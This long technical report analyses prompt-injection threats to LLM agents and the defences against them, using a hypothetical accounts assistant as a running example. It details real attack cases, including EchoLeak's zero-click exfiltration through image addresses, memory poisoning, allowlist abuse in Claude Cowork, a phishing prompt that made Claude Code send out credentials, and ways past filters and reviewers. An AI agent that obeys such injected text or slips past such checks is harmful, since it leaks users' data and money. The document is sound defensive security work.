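| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |

Deep and colleagues then tested the output filter in three runs of 500 rounds, 15,000 attacks in total, and found no leaks. The combined defences also leaked nothing in three runs. Without the filter, the combination leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no reply scored above 0.1. A single secret would have scored 0.3, so these leaks contained only the assistant's name or a few phrases. The output filter was the only individual defence that never failed, though the other layers together also protected the secrets in the run without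 it.

The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because the filter blocks almost exactly what the scoring program counts. If the model spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, both programs would miss it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a model that judges meaning, which would bring back the possibility of error. They work partly for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Still, the experiment shows that persuasion can't change the result of a fixed text comparison. Keeping the secret away from the model is safer still, as with the accounts assistant's bank credentials.

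The same approach can check part of the report to the manager. Software can compare the list of paid bills with the payment log, or write the list from the log without using the model. The list then no longer depends on the model's resistance to injection. The sentence about the dispute still does, unless the company also keeps a record of disputes that suppliers cannot edit.

### When text becomes an action

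Shi and colleagues justified checking tool calls by arguing that an agent affects the outside world only through them. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a counterexample. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim made Copilot leak data through an ordinary reply.

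The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's text made Copilot copy the most sensitive information in its prompt into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the reply, and that request sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

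The attack had to get past three defences:

- Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because its instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- Copilot removed outside links and images written in the usual form of Markdown, a notation for formatting text, but it did not recognise a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
- The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, including the attacker's.

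Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed its servers in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that there was no evidence of real attacks.

Here the harm occurred when the browser acted on the text by requesting the image. Until then the reply had disclosed nothing improper, because the employee was entitled to read everything in it. The request was not a Copilot tool call, so a monitor on those calls could not have refused it. The check has to be in the software that displays the reply, where outside images can be blocked. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a related flaw in its Q assistant by no longer turning addresses into links.

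Microsoft (2025) lists deterministic blocking of known ways to extract data among its defences. This helps against repeated attacks, but EchoLeak worked because it used a notation the filter did not cover. Willison had tagged 41 blog posts with this type of attack, including one from 2025 on Google's coding tool Antigravity, so new variants are likely. A rule that the display never contacts an outside site is easier to verify than a list of forbidden notations, though users lose working links and images.

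Programs other than browsers also act on text. Chang and colleagues describe a spreadsheet cell that made a model include control codes in its output. The macOS Terminal program interpreted the codes and sent a network request containing data from other rows, although the model had called no tool to send it. A deployer therefore has to know what every program that receives the output will do with it.

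#### Text saved to memory

Some agents save notes for later conversations. In another attack on Copilot described by Chang and colleagues, a document about Albert Einstein contained text that made Copilot write the summary the user wanted and then ask whether it was helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction in its memory, where it influenced later conversations.

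Saving a note is an action, even if the user never notices it. A policy can refuse to save text that came from an untrusted source, or ask the user first. If the policy allows the note, the note must keep its source label. Chang and colleagues warn that without the label, the note may later enter a prompt as trusted guidance, and a defence based on sources will let it through. Narisetty and colleagues avoid this in their threat model by treating all stored memory as untrusted.

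Suppose the email in Attack C made the accounts assistant save a note that it should describe every dispute with this supplier as settled. Deleting the email would not help, because the assistant would still use the note in its next report. The company would have to find the note and everything the assistant wrote using it.

#### Text passed to another agent

Sending a message to another agent is also an action, and its danger depends on what the recipient is allowed to do. If the company replaced the manager with a second agent that releases withheld payments once disputes end, the false sentence in Attack C would trigger a payment. The message would pass the check on the first agent because it is routine and goes to a permitted recipient. The harm would occur at the second agent's payment call, and a check there could stop it if the message still carried a label showing that the claim came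 from the supplier.

Such labels are easy to lose, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed when one CaMeL agent passed a hidden instruction to another inside a plain-language request. *SoK* also describes the danger of self-replicating prompts, which make an agent copy the hostile text into its own output. Each recipient can then pass the text on, and if it is saved in a shared store, it can reappear in later sessions. A check on messages between agents can look for copied passages, but it may miss them if a model rewords them.

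### Reducing the remaining risk

No check at these points shows whether the sentence about the dispute is true. A more resistant model helps, because a model that gives the email's claim only the weight it deserves will write an accurate report. Warnings in the prompt are less reliable. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) found that warnings attached to the user's question did not work against fabricated evidence. Warnings in the system prompt helped a little, but failed when the false statements were well disguised.

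More specific instructions may do better. Zhang and colleagues tried telling the models which sources to trust when they disagree. A general ranking of system, user and tool output reduced average attack success from 17.0% to 12.8%. A description of the particular workplace, including which records outrank which people's claims, reduced it to 8.9% without lowering the number of tasks completed. The second prompt contained the principles the researchers had used to build their cases, so it would probably help less elsewhere. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent would be an instruction that only the company's own dispute file can show that a dispute is over.

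The company can also make the report easier to check by requiring a source for each statement. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the log fields it relied on whenever it judges an event harmless, and that the interface show where each piece of text came from. In Attack C, the manager would see from the citation that the only evidence for a settlement was an email from the other side.

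The model should not have sole control of the citations. The EchoLeak email included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer. Software outside the model can record which emails entered the prompt and list them beside the report, whatever the model writes. But a list of forty emails is little help to a busy manager, and a label such as "based on outside content" loses its value if it appears on every line. Labels are most useful on the few statements that could lead to a harmful decision.

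Citations also do little to reveal omissions, since a missing item has no citation to check. If the company has its own list of open disputes, software can check that each one appears in the report. It can also copy each dispute's status from the list and flag any sentence by the model that contradicts that status. These checks work only if the assistant cannot change the list in response to a supplier's email.

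For the most important decisions, the company can ask for evidence that did not pass through the assistant. Before dropping its claim, it could require a settlement agreement signed by both sides and have the manager or a lawyer read the original. A second model reading the same email would be a weaker safeguard, because the same false statement might mislead it too. Checking the agreement would add some time to each dispute, but a false sentence in the weekly report would no longer be enough to make the company drop its claim.

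## When a permitted action does the harm

The execution-control layer allows the 800-dollar payment in Attack B because nothing in the tool call distinguishes the supplier's false bill from an honest one. The layer would have to allow both or refuse both, and if it refused both, the assistant could not pay the company's suppliers.

Sometimes the missing information is in the agent's own history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Injected text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy individual invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains invoice rows the user said not to send.

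Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the effect of a pending action with the user's original restriction. They tested it with two small open-weight models, running each on 120 tasks under attack. The monitor reduced the number of runs in which the agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. The number of harmless tasks completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, out of 120.

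When the researchers removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, its detection rate for violations like the auditor example fell from 86% to 20%. The monitor also needs complete records, since the rate was 64% when some events were missing.

Such a monitor would not stop Attack B, because the history would show only that the amount came from the supplier's invoice, where it should come from.

### How far narrower permissions help

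A deployer can block more harmful calls by giving the agent fewer permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, even those the current task doesn't need. It calls least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its task requires, a necessary part of defending against injection, but notes that nobody has solved how to write the right policy. According to Shi and colleagues, a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, and one written for a single task is too narrow for any other.

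*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of each further restriction. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, limits their inputs where the request determines them, and sets an order where one step depends on another. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan. Shavit applied this audit to logged runs of an older GPT-4o agent on the AgentDojo benchmark.

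| Checks applied | Attacks that would have succeeded | Harmless tasks with at least one flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and inputs | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Full audit, including the order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

Removing unneeded tools accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. The later checks lowered attack success by another seven percentage points, but they more than doubled the share of harmless tasks that were disrupted. Shavit reduced this disruption by exempting tools that only read the user's own data, because reading does no damage until the agent writes or sends something. With this exemption, the version that checks tools and inputs blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks outright, and 4.3% of attacks still reached a harmful step.

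These figures are estimates, because replaying a log cannot show whether the agent would have found another route after a refusal. They also come from an agent that was easy to attack. In a live trial with the newer GPT-5.2, none of 20 injections succeeded even without a defence, though that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%.

The full audit still allowed 10.6% of the malicious calls. One reason is that 61% of the plans' steps left their inputs open, because the user's request did not determine those inputs. For example, the request "Pay this week's bills" doesn't name the suppliers or the amounts. Even a perfect plan for that request would include a payment to the supplier in Attack B, because a genuine bill from that supplier would require the same payment.

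### What an allowlist entry grants

A permission can also allow much more than it seems to. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only a folder the user selects. A proxy program blocks connections to any site not on an allowlist. The allowlist included Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork needs it to function.

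An outside party showed Anthropic that a hostile file in the folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, and its proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted destinations.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function behind that destination, where it had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. Approving the API had meant approving uploads to anyone's account. Anthropic changed the proxy to also check on whose behalf a request is made and to reject any request without the session's own token. This check has to run inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same to Anthropic's servers as requests from any other customer.

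EchoLeak exploited a similar gap, using an approved site that would fetch any address. The same problem can occur with payments. Suppose the accounts assistant's approved list includes a payment processor that forwards money to whichever merchant a reference number identifies. That entry lets the assistant pay every merchant the processor serves, so the company's rule has to cover the reference number as well as the account.

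Lists of permitted commands often allow more than their authors intend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking the user. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice lets almost anything run. Security researcher Ariel Fogel says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that allowlists made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved.

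Listing forbidden commands is no safer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a phishing email. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something, and it included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

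All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliable that prompt was but is weak evidence of how often phishing succeeds in general. It also exposes a gap in defences that rely on the user's intentions. Anthropic's classifiers check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

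A policy derived from the user's request has the same weakness, because it would treat the theft as part of the task. Shavit tested a related case in which a different person takes over a session and starts instructing the agent. The audit detected the intruder no better than chance, because every call matched what the intruder had asked for.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the harm. A network rule could have blocked the outgoing request, and a file restriction could have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, regardless of who gave the instruction or why. The accounts assistant's approved list would protect in the same way if the manager pasted in a stranger's request for payment to a new account, as long as the manager could not change the list just by telling the assistant to.

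By August 2026, Anthropic had added a partial safeguard to Claude Code. In one mode, an automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to send them has to leave that mode or run the command personally. This would make the phishing attack harder to carry out, but the reviewer still has to detect the theft, and the attacker can also ask the victim to change the mode.

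### Asking a person to approve

When rules can't determine whether to allow an action, the layer can require a person's approval. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's permission to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's May 2026 account, and 97% according to its August figures.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

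The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces human approval. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain by the setting alone, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Reports from ordinary use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that treats past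 approvals as a lasting preference could therefore permanently allow an action that a user approved only because they were tired.

#### Rules that people write themselves

People could instead decide once, in advance, which actions to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of those seven. Participants who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%.

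Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so an approval was not always a mistake. But people who want standing rules to protect them have to write "never" in some of them.

#### What the request shows

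Better information can improve people's decisions. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to judge requests like the one to send the report to the auditor.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
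| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For instance, the last display showed reviewers that the attachment was built from individual invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each display. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be alert than a manager who sees one fraud a year.

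If the accounts assistant asks only whether to pay the supplier 800 dollars, the manager has no more information than the automatic check did. If the assistant adds that the only evidence for the work is the supplier's own invoice, the manager has a reason to ask whoever ordered the work.

### Asking less often

People may pay more attention to permission requests if they get fewer of them. Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in an operating-system sandbox that lets them read files and write inside the project folder but denies network access by default. Commands that stay within these limits run without approval, because the sandbox limits the damage a bad one can do. This cut permission requests by 84%.

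Auto mode sends most of the remaining decisions to a language model reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Injected text on a web page therefore does not reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decisions. A quick first pass flags doubtful calls, and a slower second pass reasons about them. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

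The reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, but that figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not consented to Claude overwriting the project's recorded history.

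Later tests gave somewhat better results. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its human testers. The safety company Apollo Research also wrote synthetic attacks to find its weaknesses, and after improvements it missed 7% of them, down from 12%. (A separate injection test reveals little about the reviewer, because recent Claude models resisted about 99.9% of the attacks without it.)

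This reviewer would probably allow Attack B, because a call that pays a listed supplier a normal amount fits the manager's request to pay the bills. Hiding the tool results keeps their text from influencing the reviewer, but it also hides the invoice, which might contain something suspicious. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation, noting that the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up a value or made it up.

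Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. People may give a few important questions more attention than hundreds of trivial ones, which could explain this advice despite a refusal rate of 13.6%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers a different one, but it does suggest that the user read it.

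### When the code trusts the model

Ordinary programming mistakes let some harmful actions through. Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. With either flaw, an attacker could use injected text to run a program on the computer that hosts the agent.

One flaw was in a search tool that inserted a value from the model, such as a city name, into a line of program code and ran that line. Injected text could make the model supply code instead of a city name. The developers had added a list of forbidden terms to prevent this, but the list was incomplete. The other flaw came from a function that moves files out of a sandbox. The developers had accidentally offered it to the model as a tool, with no limit on where it could put the files.

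Microsoft fixed the search tool by allowing only a small set of safe operations. It also removed the model's access to the file function and restricted the folders that function can write to. Neither fix required changing the model, and users only had to install an update.

These repairs are possible because a hotel search never needs to run a program that the model supplies. A city name is always data, so developers can separate it from commands as they do in a parameterised database query. In Attack B, by contrast, the harmful payment and the useful one are the same operation. Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool input that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. A follow-up by Microsoft (2026) describes a similar problem that the company fixed while developing AutoGen Studio, another of its agent tools. The problem showed that privileged services on an agent's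 own computer must check who is calling them, because an agent that browses hostile pages may be able to reach them.

#### Old web flaws behind a chatbot

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, find the same pattern in a range of familiar web flaws. The flaw is usually in a part of the application that trusts whatever the model produces, and the model passes the attacker's text to it. In one documented case, a shop's chatbot gave customers' addresses to anyone who supplied an order number, because the software behind it never checked whether that person had placed the order.

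The experiment used a ticket website whose assistant could fetch any web address, including administrative pages that outsiders could not reach. Seven models faced four direct attacks, ten times each. Llama 3.3 complied every time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The ten attempts were not independent because they took place in a single conversation, but the difference between models is too large for that to explain. Replacing one model with another could therefore expose the flaw to attackers without any change to the website's code.

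The researchers then listed the permitted addresses in the prompt and told the models to refuse all others. This stopped the direct attacks on every model. But when they planted a concert review containing a false notice that the list had been extended, Llama fetched the forbidden page in all ten attempts. The dependable fix is for the application to build the web address from an event number, so that the model never supplies an address.

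Some tools cannot be repaired so cleanly. An assistant that writes whole database queries must be free to choose their structure to be useful, but a parameterised query protects only the values inside a fixed structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account and a list of permitted tables. These are also permissions, and they may still allow a query that the user would not want.

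Sandboxes and the programs that run agents have had security flaws, so they need patches like any other software. Rashidi confirmed several of these flaws in a public vulnerability database.

### Choosing the remedy

The right remedy depends on whether any legitimate task requires the behaviour that did the harm. No legitimate task requires running a city name as code or giving a customer a stranger's address, so developers can remove such behaviour without making the agent less useful. Making the model more resistant to attack is a poor substitute for removing it.

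Other behaviour is sometimes legitimate, and a better policy can separate good uses from bad ones if software has the relevant fact. For Cowork's uploads, that fact was whose account would receive the files, and for the auditor's report, it was which data the file contained. The phished prompt calls for a standing limit that the user's request cannot override, because few tasks require an agent to send credentials to an unknown address.

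Attack B belongs with these cases if the company buys goods and the layer can check each bill against a reliable delivery record. Legal advice or consulting may leave no such record, and even a delivery record doesn't show that the goods were worth the price. When records can't show whether a bill should be paid, the last defence is the judgement of the model or the manager. A resistant model might detect that the approval claimed in the email appears nowhere else, or the manager might remember that nobody ordered the work.

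The company can still limit how much it loses to a mistake. The layer can allow each supplier only one payment a week, of at most 1,000 dollars. A dishonest supplier can then take no more than 1,000 dollars before someone compares the week's bills with the work done, even if the model approves every false invoice.

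## Assigning threats to layers: a worked threat model

A weekly limit caps the cost of Attack B, but it does nothing about Attack C, a stolen bank password, or an assistant stuck in a loop. To decide which control should deal with which danger, the company needs a threat model, which describes what it wants to protect, who might attack it and how, which parts of the system it relies on, and what damage the assistant could do.

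*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out such a threat model for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers run by common software. The paper contains no measurements, but the structure of its threat model suits a payments agent well. It assumes that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every later tool call and all its inputs. A control that holds under this deliberately pessimistic assumption does not depend on how well the language model resists injection.

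| Part of the threat model | For the accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | Money, bank credentials, supplier and contract data, an accurate weekly report, the assistant's saved notes, the payment log |
| Untrusted inputs | Supplier emails and invoices, text the manager pastes from them, descriptions and results of outside tools, notes based on any of these |
| Attackers' abilities | Sending an email, billing the company as an approved supplier, taking over a supplier's mailbox, publishing a plug-in, using the assistant as an employee to exceed one's own authority |
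| Trusted parts | The payment check, the approved list, the process that holds the credentials, the payment log, and the people who can change any of these |
| Possible effects | Paying a bill, sending the report, saving a note, calling an outside tool, spending money on model calls |

Podala Narasimha also includes harm with no attacker, since a model's own mistake can start a damaging series of actions.

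The trusted parts do not include the model. *SoK* includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, but it also advises developers to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction. Each view is right for some rules. The model can be left out of the trusted parts for the payment check, which does not rely on it, but not for the report's sentence about the dispute, which does.

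### From source to sink

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company applies source-sink analysis, an established technique in software security, to ChatGPT. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For the accounts assistant, a supplier's email is a source and the payment tool is a sink. The designer lists the sources and sinks, traces the paths between them, and ensures that each dangerous path has a control.

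OpenAI puts much of the control at the sink because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering. In one 2025 attack, an email disguised as a follow-up about a company restructuring claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles, and asked it to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails. Filters on incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so other systems limit how much the worker can refund.

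OpenAI's control for one kind of sink, Safe Url, is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows about fail before this point because the model refuses.

A designer can only protect the sinks on the list. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a sink as a tool call that can cause side effects if an attacker has influenced its input. This definition would exclude the image request in EchoLeak, which the browser made without a tool call, and the false sentence in Attack C. OpenAI's definition is broad enough to include the image request, if the designer thinks of it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) argues that an analysis should cover how outside inputs can reach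 and influence an agent's capabilities, as well as the dangerous operations in the program's own code.

A path from source to sink is also not in itself a violation. *Ghost in the Agent* comes with a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 open-source agent frameworks, and in half of the scenarios the attacker's content reaches or influences a sink. The labels record only whether this happens, not whether the action is unsafe. Attack A, Attack B and every legitimate bill take the same path from an email to the payment tool. The analysis therefore shows the company where it needs a control, but the company still has to work out what rule the control should enforce.

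### Two rules about combining capabilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler test. An agent is dangerous if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, because an attacker's text can then make it collect the data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this flaw. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But users can still combine all three conditions by connecting tools from different makers, and no single vendor can prevent that.

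Willison's test covers only data theft. The accounts assistant reads untrusted emails and has private data, but if it can only make payments and report to the manager, it has almost no way to send that data out. It would therefore nearly pass the test, even though Attack A could still steal money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It names three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these in any session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a human approving its actions.

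Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can stop the attack by removing any one of the properties. The assistant could read mail only from trustworthy senders, or run in a test environment with no private data. Alternatively, it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a human has checked the draft.

In the *Prompt injection* series, Willison liked the rule but pointed out a flaw. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe", although it can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as the second property, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's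 reply answers the objection, but a developer now has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting properties, which is much of the work of building a threat model.

The accounts assistant has all three properties. Limiting it to emails from known suppliers would keep out most strangers but not Attacks B and C, which come from suppliers the company already deals with. Paying only listed accounts, the equivalent of Meta's trusted recipients, stops Attack A but not Attack B. Meta states that its rule is not enough for less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in a response. Attack C is of this kind, yet a missed legal deadline could easily cost more than 900 dollars.

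Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show when withdrawing tools in this way prevents leaks. Dongol compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

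By this standard, an agent is secure if, no later than the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that the point at which the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. Withdrawing the tools later can fail. If an agent reads a hostile email and loses its sending tool just before it opens a secret file, the file is safe, but the injection may already have sent out private data in the agent's memory from an earlier session. Meta's one-way switch therefore also requires that the agent start with nothing private in its memory.

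The accounts assistant cannot give up its payment tool when it opens the first email, because it has to pay the bill in that email. The company therefore needs a way to handle threats to a tool that stays available.

### Three questions about each threat

Three questions help to decide which layer should have the main job of stopping a threat:

1. Does the harm need an effect outside the conversation, meaning something beyond words shown to a reader, such as a payment, a saved note or a network request?
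2. Can software recognise the violation from the request, the identity of whoever is making it, and the provenance of the data?
3. Does refusing the action prevent the harm?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the threat belongs to the execution-control layer. If words alone do the harm, the main defence is the model, supported by evidence the reader can get elsewhere. If software cannot detect the violation, the layer needs either another fact, such as a delivery record, or a judgement by a model or a person.

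A layer that recognises and refuses bad requests can still fail to prevent harm. The refusal may come too late, as when a thief already has the bank password. The harm may also come from an action the agent omits, which leaves the layer nothing to refuse. In one of the trading scenarios by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker tries to make an agent omit a sale that the user had authorised. Similarly, an email could make the accounts assistant skip a bill until the supplier charges a late fee. The payment check would have no call to examine, so the company would need a separate check for overdue bills.

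An approval should also be limited to a specific action. In an example by Dongol, a user named Alice approves each reply before her agent sends it. If her approval covers the next use of the sending tool, injected text can make the agent use it up on sending out private data, and the monitor then blocks Alice's real reply. If it covers only the exact reply, the injected call goes through only when its content is identical to that reply. An attacker who can time messages still learns a little, because a reply that arrives one step early reveals that the private data matches it. That leak hardly matters for payments, so the manager's approval should name the account, the amount and the bill.

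The table applies the three questions to eight threats.

| Threat | Needs an outside effect? | Recognisable? | Does refusal prevent it? | Main layer | Backup | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A: payment to an unlisted account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Payment check | Model's resistance | Someone adds the thief's account to the list |
| Attack B: false bill from a listed supplier | Yes | Only with a delivery record | Yes | Payment check using that record, otherwise the manager | Model's resistance and the weekly limit | Up to 1,000 dollars per supplier each week |
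| Attack C: false report | No | No | Only by withholding the report | Model's resistance | Dispute file and signed agreement | The manager acts on the report alone |
| Leaked bank credential | Yes | Not by the assistant's own check | Only before the leak | Separate process that holds the credential | Limits at the bank and a quick replacement | Payments within those limits before anyone notices |
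| Jailbreak for disallowed content | No | Only by judging the text | Yes, before delivery | Model's training | Provider's classifier | New wording that gets past both |
| Poisoned memory | Yes, a saved note | Yes, if data keeps its source label | Yes, before the note is saved | Check on saving notes | Model's resistance and deletion of bad notes | False notes from a trusted source |
| Malicious plug-in | Yes | Partly | Only for actions the sandbox blocks | Review before installation, and a sandbox | Model's resistance to text in the plug-in | Harm through permitted connections |
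| Runaway loop | Yes | Yes, by counting calls | No, the assistant may try again | Budget that ends the run | Alert to the manager | Money spent before the limit |

OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* is a similar table for a real product, an open-source personal assistant. It lists the current defences and remaining risk for each threat. OpenClaw relies partly on the model to defend against direct injection, and cites a 2026 public contest in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenClaw considers an injection out of scope for vulnerability reports unless it also bypasses a boundary, which fits the definition of a security boundary. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk as high when injected text changes a tool's inputs, because the defence depends on the user's judgement.

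### Threats that bypass the payment check

A thief who has the bank password can use it without going through the assistant, so the company's payment check never runs. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* separates two goals for protecting credentials: keeping them out of the text sent to the model provider, and keeping them away from the agent's own program. A general-purpose proxy that adds the password to the agent's requests achieves only the first. If the agent still writes the web address, an attacker can direct the request to a different server, and the proxy may send the password there. A payment tool with a fixed address and format achieves both goals.

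A limit enforced by the bank still applies if the password leaks. Podala Narasimha recommends doing the same in Kubernetes by enforcing rules in the cluster's own control software, so that they still apply even if someone uses a stolen token to bypass the agent's gateway.

Malicious plug-ins are already common. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) cites a count of over 300 malicious skills, a type of add-on for agents, in repositories such as ClawHub. A sandbox can limit the harm a plug-in's code does when it runs. But the model also reads the plug-in's description when it chooses a tool, and *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) discusses attacks that alter descriptions to influence this choice. The company can review a description before installing the plug-in, but Podala Narasimha points out that whoever runs an outside tool server can change its descriptions at any time. The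 approval should therefore apply only to the version reviewed.

McKerchar recommends logging each write to memory as a security event, because a saved instruction outlasts the session in which it arrived.

A runaway loop can be caused by an attacker trying to run up the company's bill or by an ordinary error. The agent may try again after a refused call, so the control has to end the run. Podala Narasimha recommends rate limits, spending caps and circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs that stop an agent after too many actions).

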